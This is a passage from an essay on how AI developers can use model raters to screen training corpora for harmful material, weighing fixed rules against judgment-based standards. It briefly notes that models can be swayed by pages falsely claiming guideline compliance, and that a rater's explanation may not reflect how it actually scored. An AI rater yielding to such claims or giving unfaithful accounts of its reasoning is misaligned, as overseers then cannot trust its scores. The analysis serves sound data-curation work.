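Those reasons also no longer apply, so a developer who finds the essay in a web crawl today needs a different reason to keep it, such as its value to historians. Copying "unless editorially justified" into a rater's prompt would therefore be a mistake, because the model would have to guess the justification. The developer could instead set exceptions in advance for whole kinds of document, such as historical archives, and leave individual exceptions to a person.

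### Texts that depend on other texts

A rater also can't judge proportion from the document alone. Suppose an article about a painkiller has nine paragraphs on how well it works and one on dependence. That might be fair for one drug and badly misleading for another, depending on the research. Wikipedia's editors judge due weight by comparing an article with reliable sources. Unless the developer gives it a summary of the current evidence, a rater model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be out of date.

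Harmless pages can also become dangerous when combined. One page might describe the history of an explosive and mention its ingredients, another might list firms that sell one of those ingredients, and a third might warn factory workers about the conditions that make the mixture unstable. A careful rater would correctly give each page a low detail score.

A developer could ask the rater to read pages in groups, but there are too many possible groups. A thousand pages on one subject make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. It would be more practical to ask a specialist which piece of information is hardest to find, then search the corpus for it. For the most dangerous weapons, a developer can filter by subject, as O'Brien and Casper's team did with biology. This removes most of the pieces, along with many harmless pages.

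### When two sound rules conflict

In this invented example, a woman who survived a bombing gives evidence to a public inquiry. Square brackets stand for particulars.

> He walked in through [entrance] three times that evening with [object]. The guards checked [one thing] and never looked at [another]. I told one of them, and he laughed.

An editor who follows the rules on terrorism should put survivors at the centre of the coverage but leave out techniques that could help another attacker. These rules conflict when a survivor says a building's guards failed and describes how the attacker got past them. The technique is her evidence, and without it readers can't judge whether she is right. An editor could find out whether the building's owners have since changed the checks, or discuss a more general wording with her, but a rater model has only the text.

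Legal systems often settle such conflicts by ranking their laws. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American federal law, which overrides conflicting state law. A rubric could likewise always put the rule on operational detail first. This would be consistent, and it would be right for a weapon that could kill thousands. But it would also remove evidence of an official failure long after anyone could exploit it.

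He and colleagues also mention a legal principle that if two provisions truly contradict each other, neither takes effect. Applying this principle would be worse for editors, because both of their rules are sound and conflict only in cases like this one.

### Older texts and other languages

A British newspaper in 1950 would probably have written that someone "committed suicide". WHO objects to the phrase because it implies a crime, but suicide was a crime in England and Wales until 1961, so the reporter was describing the law accurately. A rater that applies today's preferred wording to old newspapers would mark down almost every report of a suicide, including the compassionate ones.

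Preferred wording is also hard to translate. German words for suicide include *Selbstmord* (literally "self-murder") and *Freitod* (literally "free death"). *Selbstmord* suggests a crime, an association WHO wants to avoid, while *Freitod* can make suicide sound like a noble choice. A translated list of discouraged English phrases might catch *Selbstmord* but miss *Freitod*.

In 2023, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue to comply with a state law against library books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that the Bible is a borderline case under that law. A yes-or-no answer from the model doesn't show that the case required judgment.

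A developer can reduce these errors by telling the rater when and where a text appeared and asking whether it was contemptuous by the standards of its time. But that can excuse too much, because some old texts seemed cruel even to readers at the time, and a model can learn contempt from them however old they are.

### Harmful language and the guidelines

*News Media Framing of Suicide Circumstances and Gender* (Foriest, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that language stigmatising or glorifying suicide persists "regardless of adherence to safe reporting guidelines", although the study's design doesn't support so strong a claim. If journalists could follow every guideline and still use such language, a rubric based on those guidelines would miss part of the harm.

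The team randomly sampled 800 suicide-related articles from a collection of American news published between 2015 and 2017, and kept 200 that reported a real suicide in which the person had killed nobody else. They then took words from the Stigma of Suicide Scale, which researchers had built from a public survey. Words such as "pathetic" and "immoral" represented stigma, while "brave" and "understandable" represented glorification. The team used BERT, an older language model, to convert the words and articles into embeddings, then calculated the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

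On average, articles about men were closer than articles about women to both the stigmatizing and the glorifying words, and both differences were statistically significant.

But the team never measured whether articles followed the guidelines. It did not record whether an article described the method, named the place or quoted a note. The claim rests mainly on the finding that articles giving no reason for the death still resembled the stigmatizing words. Leaving out the reason can be a sign of following the guidelines, but such an article could still break every other rule.

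Similarity to a set of words also doesn't show that an article expresses the attitude. An article might score higher because it quotes a sister saying that her brother was never "pathetic". The averages in the paper all lie between about 0.62 and 0.71, with no comparison to articles that people had judged free of stigma, so it isn't clear what a harmless article would score. Articles about men were closer to both sets of words, which is odd because one set insults the dead and the other praises them. The measure may partly reflect something else, such as how much an article says about the person.

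The kappas for stigma and glorification, 0.84 and 0.94, seem to measure agreement about which words belonged on the lists, not about whether the articles were stigmatizing or glorifying. Some groups were also very small. Articles that mentioned earlier suicidal behaviour were especially close to both sets of words, but only four of the women were in that group.

The study gives some evidence that newspapers describe men's and women's suicides differently. Its broader claim is also plausible, since many guidelines concentrate on what to leave out, and an article can show contempt without including any of those details. Foriest and colleagues call for research on how adherence relates to harmful framing. That would require people to rate the same articles for both adherence and framing, which would be difficult given how little the TEMPOS raters agreed about glamorization.

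### Letting the model apply the standard

A developer could address all these difficulties more simply by giving a capable model the standard, explaining its purpose and letting the model decide. This would require few rules.

Some good evidence supports this view. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared models' and people's answers about whether someone had broken a rule, in cases that varied both the rule's wording and its purpose. The models' answers, like people's, depended on both. Changes to the prompt and the rating scale affected the models' answers but didn't remove this pattern, which also appeared in smaller, cheaper models. Such a model might also make up for a badly written rule, such as the line in the 0–5 safety rubric that is too severe on prevention articles.

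Kaplow's analysis also favours standards more in a corpus than in a legal system. A rule is the cheaper choice when

extra cost of writing the rule < number of decisions × saving on each decision

A small classifier scores most of the billions of pages, and it takes the same compute to run whether its training labels came from a rule or a standard. The number of pages therefore doesn't justify writing a rule, as it normally would if the rule saved even a little work on each page. Rules also have no advantage in guiding conduct, because the people who wrote the pages never saw the rubric.

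The case against relying on standards is that the results are harder to reproduce, check and challenge. He et al. asked five open models whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, there was disagreement in more than 85 percent of the conversations, including for a principle that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

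The disagreement is smaller than that suggests, because a conversation counted if even one of the five models dissented. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 percent of the time, about half of the conversations would have a dissenter (1 − 0.87⁵). For 85 percent of conversations to have one, each model would have to depart about a third of the time, which is poor agreement. Many everyday conversations also have nothing to do with humanity's benefit, so the models may have disagreed about whether the principle applied.

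The team gave the models instructions for interpreting five of the principles that caused the most disagreement, testing 12 approaches borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. The models generally disagreed most, or nearly most, without this guidance. The best approach depended on the principle, so a developer would have to test each rubric item separately.

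A single model may also give inconsistent judgments. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked leading models 500 difficult questions, 20 times each, and found that which party they favoured depended partly on chance. The questions came from cases that had split panels of judges, so the results don't mean that a model would be inconsistent about an obvious sales pitch for drugs. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers varied how they asked about the ordinary meaning of legal terms.

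Better models may not fully solve the problem. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models were less able to resist misleading legal authority. A page that falsely claims to follow WHO guidance might sway a rater in the same way. A developer could test this by adding the claim to pages the rater has already scored.

Scores are also harder to check under a standard than under a rule. Anyone can verify that an article quotes a suicide note, but if a model scores an article as "responsible", an auditor can only ask another model or person whether they agree.

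Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among models wouldn't settle the matter either, because terms such as "harmful" have several reasonable meanings. A model that picks one makes a choice about values that looks like a neutral application of the rule, and nobody in particular has to defend it. If every model picks the same meaning, people may not notice that there was a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to settle on one meaning to be useful. A developer who scores a corpus has to do the same, but someone there can decide which meaning to use and explain why.

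Capable models reduce the need for long rules about framing, but the developer still has to organise the decisions around them. Fixed rules are still better where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

### What editors do instead of writing longer rules

Newsrooms refer hard cases to senior editors, consult people who know more, and look at what they or others decided before, rather than trying to write a rule for every case. In a Poynter (2002) case study, written while the publishers were still considering the Unabomber's demand, a journalism professor says of such situations, "There aren't any rules," and recommends talking to as many people as possible. A 1977 CBS News policy told staff covering a hostage crisis to treat the authorities' recommendations as guidance but not as instruction.

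Regulators and courts also publish their decisions. Each IPSO ruling on "excessive detail" makes that standard a little more like a rule, because the next editor can compare a draft with a decided case.

A developer can do the same with a casebook, a collection of difficult texts with a decision and a reason for each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes researchers who are building a similar collection to guide chatbots. Drawing on the common law, they argue that people can often agree about a particular case when they can't agree on a general principle. An entry for the survivor's testimony might read:

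| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | A survivor's evidence to an inquiry into a bombing |
| Question | Should the account of how the bomber got past the guards stay in? |
| Decision | Keep the testimony, but describe the entrance and the object in general terms |
| Reason | Readers can still see what she accuses the guards of, and an attacker learns little |
| What would change it | Proof that the same weakness no longer exists, there or in similar buildings |
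| Responsibility | Names of the reviewers, and the date |

When a new page arrives, software could find the most similar cases and add them to the rater's prompt. The rater would name the case it followed and any important difference between that case and the new page. To find out whether the casebook helps, the developer could hold back some decided cases and compare the rater's answers on them with and without access to the rest.

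Precedents can also preserve mistakes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that some judges limit this risk by deciding only the dispute before them and avoiding broad theories. Each entry in a casebook should likewise decide only its own case. Entries also need review dates, because preferred wording and the danger of a detail can both change.

A rater needs a way to postpone a decision, as courts can, and an "uncertain" band provides one. A page could go into it if repeated ratings fall on both sides of a cut-off, if two rater models disagree, or if two rules conflict. Without the band, the rater has to guess a category for such a page, and the small classifier learns that guess as if it were a fact.

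People can't read every uncertain page. Suppose that 2 percent of a billion pages deal with dangerous subjects and that 5 percent of those are uncertain. That makes a million pages, and at three minutes each, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work. The developer therefore needs a default for pages that nobody reads. The default could be to remove pages about weapons capable of mass killing. For most other subjects, keeping the pages at a lower weight would lose less than removing them.

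Experts can review a sample of pages matched to their subjects, so that an addiction nurse reads drug alerts and a historian reads old newspapers. The sample should include pages from outside the band, because several models can give the same wrong answer. Reviewers should decide independently, then discuss their disagreements, as Kunjar and colleagues' coders did. The most instructive disagreements can become new entries in the casebook. The experts advise, as the authorities did under the CBS policy, and a named person at the developer makes the decision.

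That person should record the reason when making the decision. IPSO expects the same of an editor who claims a public-interest exception, because it is easy to think of a good reason afterwards. A rater model's explanation can help find errors, but it can't replace this record, since the model didn't choose the policy and the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its score.

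Bob Steele, who directed Poynter's ethics programme in 1995, thought the two newspapers should wait until the danger had passed and then explain how and why they made their decision. A developer could follow his advice by publishing its casebook, with the dangerous details removed, so that suicide-prevention charities, drug services and historians could challenge entries they thought were wrong.
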